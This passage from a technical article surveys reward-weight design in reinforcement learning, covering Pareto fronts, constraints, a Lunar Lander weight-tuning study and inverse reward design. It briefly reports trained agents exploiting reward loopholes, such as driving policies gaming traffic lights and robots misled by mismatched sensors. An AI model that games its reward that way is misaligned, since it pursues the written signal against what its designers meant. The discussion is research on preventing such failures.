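| 0.60 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At least one of the first two policies always scores 5 or more, so the balanced policy never wins. As w passes one half, the best policy jumps from one extreme to the other. A designer who tunes the weights by hand will see a car that is either too slow or too rough, and may keep searching for weights that produce something in between, though none exist. If the balanced policy scored (6, 6), it would win whenever w was between 0.4 and 0.6.

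The balanced policy is still a reasonable choice, because neither of the others beats it on both objectives. Researchers call the set of such policies the Pareto front. Weighted sums miss the parts of the front that lie below a straight line between two other policies, as (4, 4) does here. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025), training on small tasks with 11 different weight settings failed to find the trade-offs in such regions. The problem is probably less common in robotics. Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) note in *AMOR* that the front in continuous robot control usually has no such regions.

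Choosing between policies at random closes the gap if only averages matter. A car that is fast on half its trips and comfortable on the other half averages (5, 5), which beats (4, 4). *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) explains that the set of achievable averages has no dents once policies can be random. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, with two objectives, mixing at most two non-random policies is enough to get the best averages under any preference that always favors improving either objective.

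But a weighted sum gives the agent no reason to choose an even mix. At w = 0.5, both extremes and every mix of them score 5, and at any other weight one extreme scores higher. An even mix also doesn't help a passenger who wants each trip to be tolerable, since every trip is still either rough or slow.

Another solution, the basis of Tchebycheff scalarisation, is to score each policy by its largest shortfall from the ideal, which here is (10, 10). The extreme policies each fall short by 10 on one objective and the balanced policy by 6, so the balanced policy scores best. Training with this score is harder because the agent can no longer add up a single reward step by step. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, report that such methods are often unstable with neural networks, and propose switching to a smoother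 formula when the objectives conflict. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes several other non-linear formulas that failed in practice despite looking good in theory.

### Limits instead of penalties

A designer can also set limits on some outcomes and let the agent maximise the rest. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) tested this on video-game characters, using a task much like the earlier one with penalties for lava and running out of energy. On its way to the goal, the agent had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and have energy left 99% of the time.

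They first tried penalties, with seven possible weights for each requirement:

| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Several |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

A finer search might have found weights that worked for all three, but at a much higher cost.

With limits, the designer states how often a behavior is acceptable, for example that the agent may be on lava at most 1% of the time. The algorithm still uses penalty weights, but it sets them itself, raising a weight while the agent breaks the limit and lowering it once the agent complies. Agents trained this way could meet each requirement and still do the task.

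But when the researchers imposed five limits at once, the agent obeyed all of them and never learned to reach the goal. They fixed this by adding a sixth limit requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes, and by using the task's dense reward to help it get there. The method also worked with four limits on a larger and more realistic map, although training took up to 50 million steps.

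Limits on how often something happens are easy to state, but it can be hard to choose a number for other quantities. Roy and colleagues mention earlier researchers who first had to train an agent without limits to see what values were typical.

A limit also treats everything on the permitted side as equally good. An agent that is on lava 1% of the time gains nothing by reducing this to 0.1%, unless doing so helps with the task. And because these limits apply to averages, an agent can meet them with very uneven behaviour. Suppose the designer of the car maximises speed while requiring an average comfort score of at least 3. Of the three policies, the balanced one is the fastest that meets this limit. But a car that is fast on 70% of trips and comfortable on the other 30% averages 7 for speed and 3 for comfort. It meets the limit and is faster on average than the balanced policy, even though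 most passengers get no comfort.

### Choosing after training

Designers can avoid setting weights or limits in advance by training a range of policies and choosing one after seeing the results. A person who wants (4, 4) can then pick it, provided the training method finds it. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, a method that tracks many trade-offs at once found most of the trade-offs that the weighted sums had missed.

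Large tasks usually call for a single policy that takes the weights as an input. Alegre and colleagues trained simulated characters and a two-legged robot to copy recorded human movements, using seven reward components that covered features such as foot position, speed and smoothness. Each training episode used a new random set of weights, which the policy received as input. After training, the researchers could change the weights and see the behaviour change immediately.

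Training took about five days per character. The researchers then spent about one day adjusting the weights on the real robot until it could do a double pirouette. With ordinary training, each adjustment would have required another five days of training. They found that no fixed set of weights was enough, because the robot needed a high weight on speed at the start, to build up its spin, and a high weight on smoothness at the end.

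This flexibility can make a policy perform worse. Alegre and colleagues' policy learned more slowly than one trained on fixed weights and still earned somewhat less reward at the end of training. The loss can be larger in driving. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) compared several ways of training one policy to behave in different ways. The version that took three reward weights as input had a goal score of 94.70% and did worse than an ordinary policy. The best method didn't use reward weights as input and reached 99.29%. *PCHC* (2026), which lets users adjust how a humanoid robot moves, limits the risk by keeping the reward for the essential task out of the trade-off.

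Some weights also matter much more than others. When Distelzweig and colleagues removed the comfort penalty, uncomfortable manoeuvres rose from 0.62 to 5.12 per trip. When they cut the weight on lane alignment to about a fiftieth of its original value, almost nothing changed, probably because the other reward components already kept the car aligned with its lane.

Choosing the weights later doesn't help with outcomes that the reward leaves out. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars with adjustable weights and got the range of driving styles they wanted. But the cars exploited a loophole at traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

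## How much hand-set weights vary from person to person

Two people who want the same behaviour can set very different weights for it. The most direct evidence is the Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, in which 11 practitioners each set all eight weights by hand.

### Eleven sets of weights for one task

The participants all had a master's degree or a doctorate and used reinforcement learning in their work. They adjusted the weights to fit an expert's preferences rather than a goal of their own. One of the researchers acted as the expert, watched 148 pairs of landing clips and picked the better clip in each. Before adjusting the weights, the participants saw 15 of these pairs with the expert's choices and read descriptions and code for the eight components. The instructions put touching down on the pad first.

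After each change, participants saw the return of every clip under their new weights, so they could check whether the clips the expert preferred had higher returns. Six of the eleven participants also saw a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a score from −1 to 1 for how closely a reward's ranking of trajectories matches the expert's. If there are no ties, a TAC of 0.62 means the reward agrees with the expert on 81% of pairs. The researchers trained agents only afterwards, using each person's final weights.

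In the table, C1 to C5 are the people without TAC feedback and F1 to F6 are the people with it. "On pad" is the share of 125 test runs that touched down on the pad.

| | Distance | Speed | Tilt | Legs | Side engine | Main engine | Crash | Landing | TAC | On pad | Changes made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −10 | 10 | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| C2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.1 | −2 | 100 | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
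| C3 | −55.5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 20 | 100 | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| C4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −10 | 10 | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| C5 | −2,000 | −10 | −10 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1,000 | 1,000 | 0.64 | 99.2% | 86 |
| F1 | −2 | −1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.05 | −5 | 1,000 | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| F2 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| F3 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 5 | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
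| F4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 16.8% | 55 |
| F5 | −10 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 | −0.05 | −25 | 78 | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| F6 | −100 | −5 | −100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −50 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 99.2% | 89 |
| Default | −100 | −100 | −100 | 10 | −0.03 | −0.3 | −100 | 100 | 0.62 | 100% | |

Ten of the 11 chose dense rewards, much like the 97% who shaped their rewards in Booth and colleagues' study. F4 rewarded only a safe landing, and the resulting agents reached the pad in about one in six runs.

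The average success rate was 20% without TAC feedback and 63% with it, and people with feedback reported about 30% less mental workload. The difference in success was significant (p = 0.04 in a one-sided test), but all of the control group's successes came from C5. A different result for one or two people could have removed the difference.

More tuning didn't reliably help. Participant F2 got a perfect score after five changes, while C3 got zero after 79. People made 50 changes on average without TAC feedback and 44 with it.

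### Wrong signs

The paper notes that the weights varied widely but doesn't analyse them further. The comparisons below are new calculations from its published table.

Distance weights range from −2,000 to +3. Two people, C4 and F3, chose positive weights, which reward the lander for moving away from the pad. They may have misread the component. The study materials call it "Progress toward the landing pad", which suggests a positive weight, but it measures the change in distance, which is negative when the lander moves closer.

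F3's reward still favours landing, but not on the pad. Without discounting, a lander that descends from the top of the screen to the pad loses about 4 points (3 × 1.4) and earns 13 for touching down with both legs and coming to rest. A lander that settles near the edge of the screen earns the same 13 points but loses only about 1.

C3 rewarded the lander for firing its engines and even for crashing. Firing the side engine earns 5 points per step, which adds up to about 500 points if the lander does it for as long as possible, given the study's discount factor of 0.99. A safe landing earns at most 100 points and ends the run. C4 made a milder version of the same mistake.

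Three people gave important components the wrong sign, and all three scored zero. F2 also rewarded the lander for speeding up, with a weight of +0.1. This did no visible harm, because changes in speed mostly cancel over a run and the weight is tiny compared with the 10 points for landing.

### Four good rewards with different ratios

C5, F2, F5 and F6 all wrote rewards whose agents landed on the pad in at least 99% of runs. Only the ratios between weights affect the best policy, so a fair comparison needs a common scale. Dividing each person's weights by their landing weight gives:

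| | Distance | Speed | Tilt | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | −2 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −1 |
| F2 | −0.1 | +0.01 | −0.01 | −1 |
| F5 | −0.13 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.32 |
| F6 | −0.01 | −0.0005 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Default | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The distance weights still differ by a factor of 200, and so do the crash weights. All four people gave tilt about the same relative weight, but a good landing doesn't require that weight. Tilt's relative weight is 50 to 100 times as large in the default reward, which works just as well.

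These differences in weights matter little in Lunar Lander because rewards for getting closer mostly cancel over a run, and an agent that has learned to land every time no longer receives the crash penalty, whatever its size. Neither reason has much to do with the game's physics.

The four rewards weight fuel differently, and the success rate doesn't measure fuel use. F2 and F6 gave fuel no weight, so their agents had no direct reason to save it.

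### Two similar rewards with opposite results

C1 and F2 gave the same weights to distance, legs, crashing and landing, but C1's agents never landed on the pad and F2's always did. Their different weights for speed and tilt probably don't explain this, since those components mostly cancel too. The remaining difference is that C1 subtracted 0.1 points for each step with the main engine on and 0.1 for each step with the side engine on, while F2 didn't penalize either.

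The default reward subtracts 0.3 points for each step of the main engine at full power. Its estimate of the fuel penalty for a competent landing is 30 points, or about 100 steps. Under C1's weights, those steps lose 10 points, as much as the landing earns. Landing is still better than crashing if late rewards count in full, because a crash scores 22 points less, including the points for the legs. It would take 220 engine penalties to make up that difference.

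Discounting makes the comparison between crashing and landing closer. Suppose a lander that never fires its engines crashes after 80 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the crash is worth −4.5 points at the start of the run. Ignoring the smaller components, a slow landing that takes 300 steps and incurs 200 engine penalties is worth about −5.9, which is worse than crashing. A landing in 150 steps with 100 penalties is worth about −3.0, which is better. So C1's weights probably don't make crashing the best policy, as long as the agent can find a quick landing.

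The agent may never find a way to land. An agent that picks throttle settings at random fires each engine about half the time. Over 80 steps under C1's weights, this loses about 5.5 points, more than the crash does. Before the agent has ever landed, it can more than halve its losses by leaving the engines off, but then it won't learn to land.

The same calculation for C2, the other person who scored zero without a wrong sign, gives a loss of 9.7 points from the engines and 0.9 from the crash. For the five people whose agents landed on the pad in most runs, random firing loses less than a crash. Accumulated engine penalties are therefore a plausible explanation for both failures, although it is easy to find a pattern in so few rewards after seeing the results. Retraining with C1's engine weights set to zero would test this directly.

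This may also explain why C1's reward had a higher TAC than F2's. When both clips in a pair were failures, the expert preferred a quick crash that saved fuel to a long hover followed by a crash. An engine penalty helps rank such pairs correctly, even if it stops an agent from learning to land.

### Limits of the study

A sample of eleven people is enough to show that weights can vary enormously, but too small to estimate how often practitioners make a given mistake. The participants also couldn't judge their rewards by watching a trained agent, as most designers do. A designer who saw C4's lander fly away from the pad would probably have fixed the sign error.

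The study used the preferences of only one expert, who was one of its authors. It therefore measures how differently people translate someone else's goal into numbers, not how much their own goals differ. The success rates come from a single learning algorithm, with five training runs per reward, so a reward that failed here might work with another algorithm.

### Which weights have room to vary

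Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025) tested more systematically how much reward weights can vary and still work, in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*. They trained over 500 policies, most of them to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. In one task, the arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The reward had a bonus for pressing the right button, a penalty for the finger's distance from it and an optional penalty for effort.

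They changed one weight at a time:

| Weight | Values tested | Result in the button task |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0 to 100 | Without an effort penalty, every value from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success |
| Distance | 0.1 to 10 | Little difference without an effort penalty |
| Effort | 0.05 to 20 | Values above 10 caused failure with three of four ways of measuring effort |

The bonus could therefore vary by a factor of 200 and the distance weight by a factor of 100. (The paper says the distance weights spanned three orders of magnitude, but the values it lists span two.) Training time varied even when the success rate stayed the same. Agents needed 12 million steps with a bonus of 8 and 24 million with a bonus of 100. With a bonus of 0.25 or less, they usually moved to the button but failed to press it.

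The range of workable weights was narrower for effort. With some measures of effort, success started to fall at a weight of 2. When the weight was too high, one arm didn't move, and another rose without bending at the elbow. Weights below 0.2 sometimes led to clumsy habits, such as struggling to press the red button. *What Makes a Model Breathe?* (2025), an earlier study of 60 policies by the same group, also found that too much weight on effort stopped the arm and too little made its movements irregular.

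In the button task, the agent gets the bonus once per press but is penalized for effort at every step. Selder and colleagues also tested a tracking task, where the agent got the bonus at every step its finger stayed inside a moving target. A bonus of 8 did worse there than smaller ones, they suspect because the bonus accumulates. Lunar Lander fits this explanation. Its one-off rewards for landing and crashing could vary a great deal without ruining the reward, while a tenth of a point per step for the engines may have been enough to ruin C1's.

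A task can have many good sets of weights and still be hard for people to get right. Selder and colleagues conclude that designers don't need to find one precise set, but they started from weights that worked, changed one at a time and always kept the signs right. The Lunar Lander participants had to choose eight weights together, and six of the 11 ended up with a success rate below 20%.

### Harmless differences and mistakes

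People can choose different weights and still be asking for the same thing. One participant in Booth and colleagues' study thought the overall scale of the reward "must be very large, I think, since you might only see little food", but someone who chose a small scale might be asking for the same behavior.

Weights vary widely even when a computer fits them to one person's preferences. Muslimani and colleagues fitted Lunar Lander weights to the expert's 148 choices ten times, changing only the random starting point. All ten sets of weights matched the expert's preferences about equally well, with a TAC between 0.81 and 0.88. But the landing weight ranged from 8 to 99, and even the ratio of the distance weight to the landing weight varied about eightfold. Three of the ten sets rewarded the lander for using its main engine. The expert's choices don't contain enough information to determine eight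 weights, so we shouldn't expect two people who watched 15 pairs to agree on them.

Other differences are mistakes, because the best policy under the weights isn't what the person wanted. Clear examples are the wrong signs in Lunar Lander and the rewards in Hungry-Thirsty that kept the agent at the water. Mistakes can also make one person's weights vary over time. For example, participant P20 in Booth and colleagues' study switched within an hour from penalising the agent for being fed but thirsty to rewarding it, although the goal stayed the same.

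Designers can tell a harmless difference in weights from a mistake only by working out what behavior each reward leads to. In tasks larger than Hungry-Thirsty, they have to train agents to find out, and a failure might come from the weights or from the learning algorithm.

People can also differ in how they judge behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of seven people's ratings of a simulated robot arm. Arms trained on these models got average scores from −13 to −48 on the task's own reward, while an arm trained directly on that reward scored −3.5. The person whose ratings gave the best result with one training method also gave the best result with another, which suggests that the ratings, and not just luck, affected the scores. But we can't tell from the scores whether the other six people were less accurate or wanted something slightly different from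 the arm.

### Individual driving styles

People sometimes have different goals, and then their weights will differ even if they set them carefully. In driving, the best-studied case, one person may accept hard braking to save time and another may not. Researchers usually infer these preferences from how people drive instead of asking them for weights.

The standard approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. A common version assumes that a person is more likely to choose a trajectory the higher its return:

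P(trajectory) = exp(return) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(return) over all available trajectories, which makes the probabilities add to 1. If a driver has two options with returns of 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance of choosing the better one. The computer searches for the weights that make the driver's actual choices most likely.

Under this formula, doubling all the weights changes the returns to 4 and 2 and raises the 73% to 88%. So a driver with larger fitted weights makes more consistent choices, but doesn't necessarily care more about anything. To compare what two drivers want, one still has to look at the ratios between each driver's weights.

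Some models avoid this problem by giving each driver a single number. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025) models drivers at intersections without traffic lights. All drivers share the same basic costs, but each has a learned weight on safety, and a higher weight means more cautious driving. *SocialTraj* (2025) estimates an angle for each driver's social value orientation, which is roughly how much they care about other people's outcomes compared with their own. The estimate uses a single trajectory, so it is useful for predicting what a nearby car will do next. But it is weak evidence about the driver's lasting preferences, since a normally patient person may drive impatiently when they are late.

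*Driving Like Yourself* (2026) compared reward models learned from recorded trips. The models differed less within a driving style than between styles in the same scenario. They also reproduced the differences that the researchers measured within and between individual drivers. This supports the idea that drivers have recognisable styles, although one person's driving also varies.

Different goals can have large effects on the weights. For the racing game Gran Turismo 7, Muslimani and colleagues asked experts to rank recorded races from most aggressive to most timid. They then fitted two weights, one for overtaking and one for collisions, six times for each style:

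| Style | Weight on overtaking | Penalty for collisions | Collisions per race after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2.7 to 2.8 | 0 to 0.1 | 24 |
| Timid | 0 | 2.2 to 4.9 | 1 |

The rewards fitted for the two styles differ far more than repeated fits for the same style, so the gap isn't an accident of fitting. However, the timid rewards had a TAC of about −0.27, so they ranked more pairs wrongly than correctly. They still produced timid driving, so the behaviour is better evidence than the fit.

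Fitted weights may also need correction before use. In *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026), researchers recorded pairs of people driving small vehicles side by side and fitted one set of weights to all of them. Weights fitted this way predicted the drivers' choices better than equal weights did. But the fitting treated each moment separately, so it did not account for problems that build up during a run, such as the vehicles swapping sides or spinning in place. The researchers therefore changed several weights before using them in the vehicles' planner. People make a similar mistake when they judge a reward by looking at single states.

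Other systems let users state a preference without choosing the weights themselves. In *Drive My Way* (2026), a language model turns a request for conservative, neutral or aggressive driving into weights for safety, efficiency and comfort, and experts then revise them. The final weights depend on what the experts think "aggressive" should mean. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025), the reward for basic driving skill is fixed, and users set only the balance between speed, efficiency, aggressiveness and comfort.

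All of this research assumes that recorded driving or a short instruction shows what a person wants from a car, but a driver who brakes late may not enjoy riding in a car that does the same.

### Asking for weights in different ways

Asking people for their weights directly has its own problems, which decision analysts have studied for decades. They help people to choose between options such as jobs or building sites by scoring each option on several attributes and adding up the scores with weights, just as a reward function does. They have several ways of asking for the weights:

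| Method | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Direct | Gives each attribute a number |
| SMART | Gives the least important attribute 10 points and rates the others upwards from there |
| Swing | Imagines every attribute at its worst, gives 100 points to the one they would improve first, and gives fewer to the others |
| Tradeoff | Adjusts one attribute until two imaginary options are equally good |
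| AHP | Compares attributes in pairs and says how much more important one is than the other |

Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997), in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, had 407 people use five weighting methods to compare three jobs that interested them. In theory, every method should give the same person the same weights. The same job came first under every method for 69% of people, and the whole ranking stayed the same for 56%. People were about equally satisfied with the scores from each method when they didn't know which method had produced them.

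The researchers attribute the differences in weights largely to the numbers people tend to use. With SMART, the least important attribute gets 10 points, and people often give the others multiples of 10. With AHP, the weights depend less on the wording of the answers than on the numbers assigned to them. On the original scale, "slightly more important" stands for a ratio of 3 to 1, which gives two attributes weights of 75% and 25%. On a revised scale, the same phrase stands for 1.5 to 1, which gives 60% and 40%.

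Earlier experiments found similar disagreements. In *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement* (Borcherding and colleagues, 1991), 200 people used four methods to weight attributes of possible nuclear waste sites. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen report that the weights from the method that asks people to put a price on each attribute didn't correlate with those from the other three.

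However, different weights often lead to the same choices. In *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights*, Schoemaker and Waid (1982) had 70 people use several methods for determining weights and then choose between 20 pairs of options. The methods gave systematically different weights but on average predicted people's choices about equally well. Only equal weighting was clearly worse. Similarly, in the Lunar Lander results, four people with very different ratios all got good landings.

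When people set weights, they also tend to overlook how much each attribute varies between the options. Suppose someone says that salary is twice as important as commuting time. That may be reasonable if the jobs on offer differ by $20,000 a year, but if they differ by only $200, salary should hardly affect the choice. People often give it much the same weight in both cases. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite a 1995 study by Fischer in which direct weighting had this problem and the swing and tradeoff methods did better.

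The Lunar Lander participants typed in their weights directly, which is close to the method that did worst in Fischer's study. A swing question would be more concrete, such as whether it matters more to land on the pad instead of 0.4 half-screens away or to save 100 steps of main-engine fuel. Answering it would also remind the designer that a small penalty per step can add up to a large one over a run.

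### Averaging several people's weights

When several people disagree, averaging their weights looks like a fair compromise. But because people can choose any scale, the person with the largest numbers has the most influence. Take two people who want opposite trade-offs between speed and comfort:

| | Weight on speed | Weight on comfort | Ratio of speed to comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
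| Ben | 300 | 100 | 3 |
| Average | 150.5 | 51.5 | 2.9 |

The average is almost exactly what Ben wanted. If Anna had written 1,000 and 3,000, the average would have been close to what she wanted instead, even though her preferences would have been the same.

Single participants also largely determine the average weights in Lunar Lander. The average distance weight of the 11 participants is −197, and C5 accounts for 92% of the total. F6 accounts for 75% of the landing total. The average weight for the side engine is +0.33, so the averaged reward would encourage the lander to fire it. Only two of the 11 participants wanted that, and almost all of the effect comes from C3's weight of 5.

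Putting everyone's weights on the same scale before averaging them helps, but the result depends on the scale chosen. If Anna and Ben both divide their weights by their weight on comfort, their speed weights become 0.33 and 3, so on average speed gets 1.67 times the weight of comfort. If they divide by their weight on speed instead, comfort gets 1.67 times the weight of speed.

The average depends on the units even if the designer first makes each person's weights add up to 1, which seems more neutral. In the original units, Anna's weights become 0.25 and 0.75, Ben's become 0.75 and 0.25, and the average is an even split. If the designer measured comfort in units ten times as large, both people would need comfort weights ten times as large to express the same preferences. Scaling these weights to add up to 1 and averaging them would give a result that, converted back to the original units,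 favours speed by about 1.5 to 1.

Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root avoids both problems. For Anna and Ben, this gives √(0.33 × 3) = 1, an even split, whatever the scale or units. But this method doesn't work if someone gives a component zero weight, as four of the 11 participants did for both engines, or if people disagree about the sign.

One could treat rewards with wrong signs as mistakes rather than opinions and remove them before averaging. That would exclude C3, C4 and F3, whose agents never landed on the pad, but also F2, whose agents landed there every time.

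## Treating written weights as evidence of what the designer meant

A robot could treat a designer's weights as evidence of what the designer wanted, rather than taking them literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) turned this idea into a method. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She has only grass and dirt in mind, and her reward works well on maps of those. But it doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that maximises the reward as written may drive straight into any lava it meets.

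Alice's weights are good evidence of what she wanted for grass and dirt, because a bad choice there would have produced bad behaviour on her maps. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so her weights are no evidence of what she wanted for lava.

### From intended weights to written ones

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, by their own standards, in the training setting. As a formula, this is

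P(w′ | w, M) ∝ exp(β · V(w, w′))

Here w stands for the designer's intended weights, which nobody observes, and w′ for the weights the designer writes down. M is the training setting. V(w, w′) is the average return, scored with w, of an agent that pursues w′ in M. β sets how good the designer is at choosing w′.

Suppose one written reward leads to behaviour worth 10 points to the designer and another leads to behaviour worth 8. With β at 1, the designer is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to write the better reward. With β at 0.1, the ratio is about 1.2, and with β at 0, the designer is equally likely to write either.

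The robot needs the reverse: how likely each set of intended weights is, given the written ones. Bayes' rule gives

P(w | w′, M) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · V(w, w′)) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability that the designer intended the weights w. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · V(w, v)) over every reward v the designer could have written.

Z is easy to overlook, but it can do all the work. Suppose Alice's training map has two routes to the target, one over six cells of dirt and one over four cells of grass. Reaching the target is worth 10 points and each cell of dirt −1. To keep the sum short, suppose she could have written only two rewards, one that sends the robot over the dirt and one that sends it over the grass. She wrote the first. With β at 1:

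| What Alice intends | Return on dirt | Return on grass | Chance that she writes the dirt reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass at −2 per cell | 4 | 2 | 88% |
| Grass at −1 per cell | 4 | 6 | 12% |

The dirt route is worth 4 under both candidates, so the numerator is the same for both. The candidates differ in the value they give to what Alice passed up, and only Z includes that value. If the candidates started out equally likely, there is now an 88% chance that she minds grass more than dirt.

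In a real task, nobody can compute Z exactly. Eight weights with nine possible values each give about 43 million rewards, and computing Z requires finding the behaviour that each one produces. At an hour per reward, that would take a single machine about 4,900 years. If the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many rewards.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first sums over a random sample of rewards. The second sums over possible trajectories, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning, a method researchers also use to infer driving styles. The robot computes how it would behave in training under the written reward, then treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

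The written weights matter only through the behaviour they produce in training. This helps with dense rewards, because the robot doesn't have to distinguish weights that describe the task from weights that are hints.

### The robot meets lava

Suppose two candidates differ only in their weight for lava. One gives it 0 per cell, the value a program would use if Alice never set that weight, and the other gives it −5. Her map has no lava, so every route on it has the same return under both candidates, and V and Z are the same too. If the candidates were equally likely before she wrote her reward, they remain equally likely afterward.

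On a new map, the robot can drive straight to the target over two cells of dirt and two of lava, or go around over eight cells of dirt:

| Route | Return if lava is 0 | Return if lava is −5 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 8 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Around | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average reward across the candidates drives through the lava, even though it represents the uncertainty correctly. Averaging over the candidates is the same as planning with a single reward that puts lava at −2.5. To make use of the uncertainty, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards, which in this example makes it go around the lava.

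Adding the same amount to every option's reward never changes which option has the best average. But if the amount differs between candidate reward functions, it can change which option has the best worst case. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore needs a reference point, such as staying where it is. In the researchers' tests, the best reference point was the robot's typical behaviour in training, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

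They then tested the method in a grid they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred the intended reward and planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally.

The method also helped against a form of reward hacking. In this version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. Rewards based on either sensor fit the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot went to the real target, where both agreed.

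A harder version had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements per cell. The method still worked when the written reward was a weighted sum of those measurements. Both kinds of robot did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. Robots that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier was likely to label some of the lava as the target. Inference became harder for the other robots because the behaviour they had to explain was based on the classifier's labels, which aren't a weighted sum of the raw measurements. They had to find weights that fit that behaviour as well as work out how uncertain those weights were.

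These experiments show that the inference works when its assumptions hold. They don't test whether designers behave as the formula assumes, because no person wrote the rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also admit that the caution has a drawback, since a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

### A separate reward for each environment

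If a written reward is only evidence about the settings the designer had in mind, one reward doesn't have to cover them all. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets designers write a different reward for each environment. This was meant to address a common frustration in tuning, where a change that fixes the behaviour in one environment breaks it in another.

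The method combines the rewards by multiplying the probabilities:

P(w | all written rewards) ∝ P(w) · P(w′₁ | w, M₁) · P(w′₂ | w, M₂) · …

A designer who writes a separate reward for each map has to weigh only the terrains on that map, such as dirt against grass on one and dirt against lava on another. The rewards don't have to share a scale, because only the route each one produces matters. Averaging the raw weights would require a common scale.

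Ratner and colleagues tested this on people recruited online. Thirty set weights with sliders for five grid worlds, and 60 set four weights for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both methods, setting a separate reward for each environment and setting one reward for all of them. The researchers then measured regret, the return the robot lost compared with the best possible route, in new environments.

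Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret. People also rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. Some of the gain might have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the task, so the researchers also applied the inference to the single rewards. In the grid worlds this reduced regret, but separate design was still clearly better.

In three follow-up studies in grid worlds, with 80 people each, the gains were smaller, averaging 25.7% less time and 43.6% less regret. Separate design helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With all five on every map, the designer still had to solve the full problem for each one, and with only two, the trade-offs were trivial under either method. Separate design clearly saved time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

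The follow-ups also found that maps on which few rewards produced the right route took longer to design for but led to less regret later. When many different rewards produce the right route, the designer's choice reveals little about what they meant.

All these participants saw the route their weights were supposed to produce, so the studies measure how well people translate a known behaviour into numbers, which is only part of a designer's job.

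### Asking about the cases that matter

A designer's final reward shows which behaviour they like best in training, but little about how they rank the rest. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a program that buys flights. Alice adjusts its reward until it picks the flight she wants, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The program could instead ask her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stopovers. With one, it would buy a $6 overnight flight, and with the other, an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice shows how much she dislikes flying at night.

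Such questions can help a lot. Naming the best of ten possible rewards has ten possible answers, while ranking them all has more than 3.6 million. In tests with simulated designers, after about five small questions, the resulting behaviour in new settings was better than with ordinary inverse reward design, even when the program chose the questions at random. Choosing the most informative questions worked better still. Some questions asked for a single weight, with the others held fixed.

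But questions about the training setting can't reveal the weight of something that isn't in that setting. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn about lava if the map has no lava in it.

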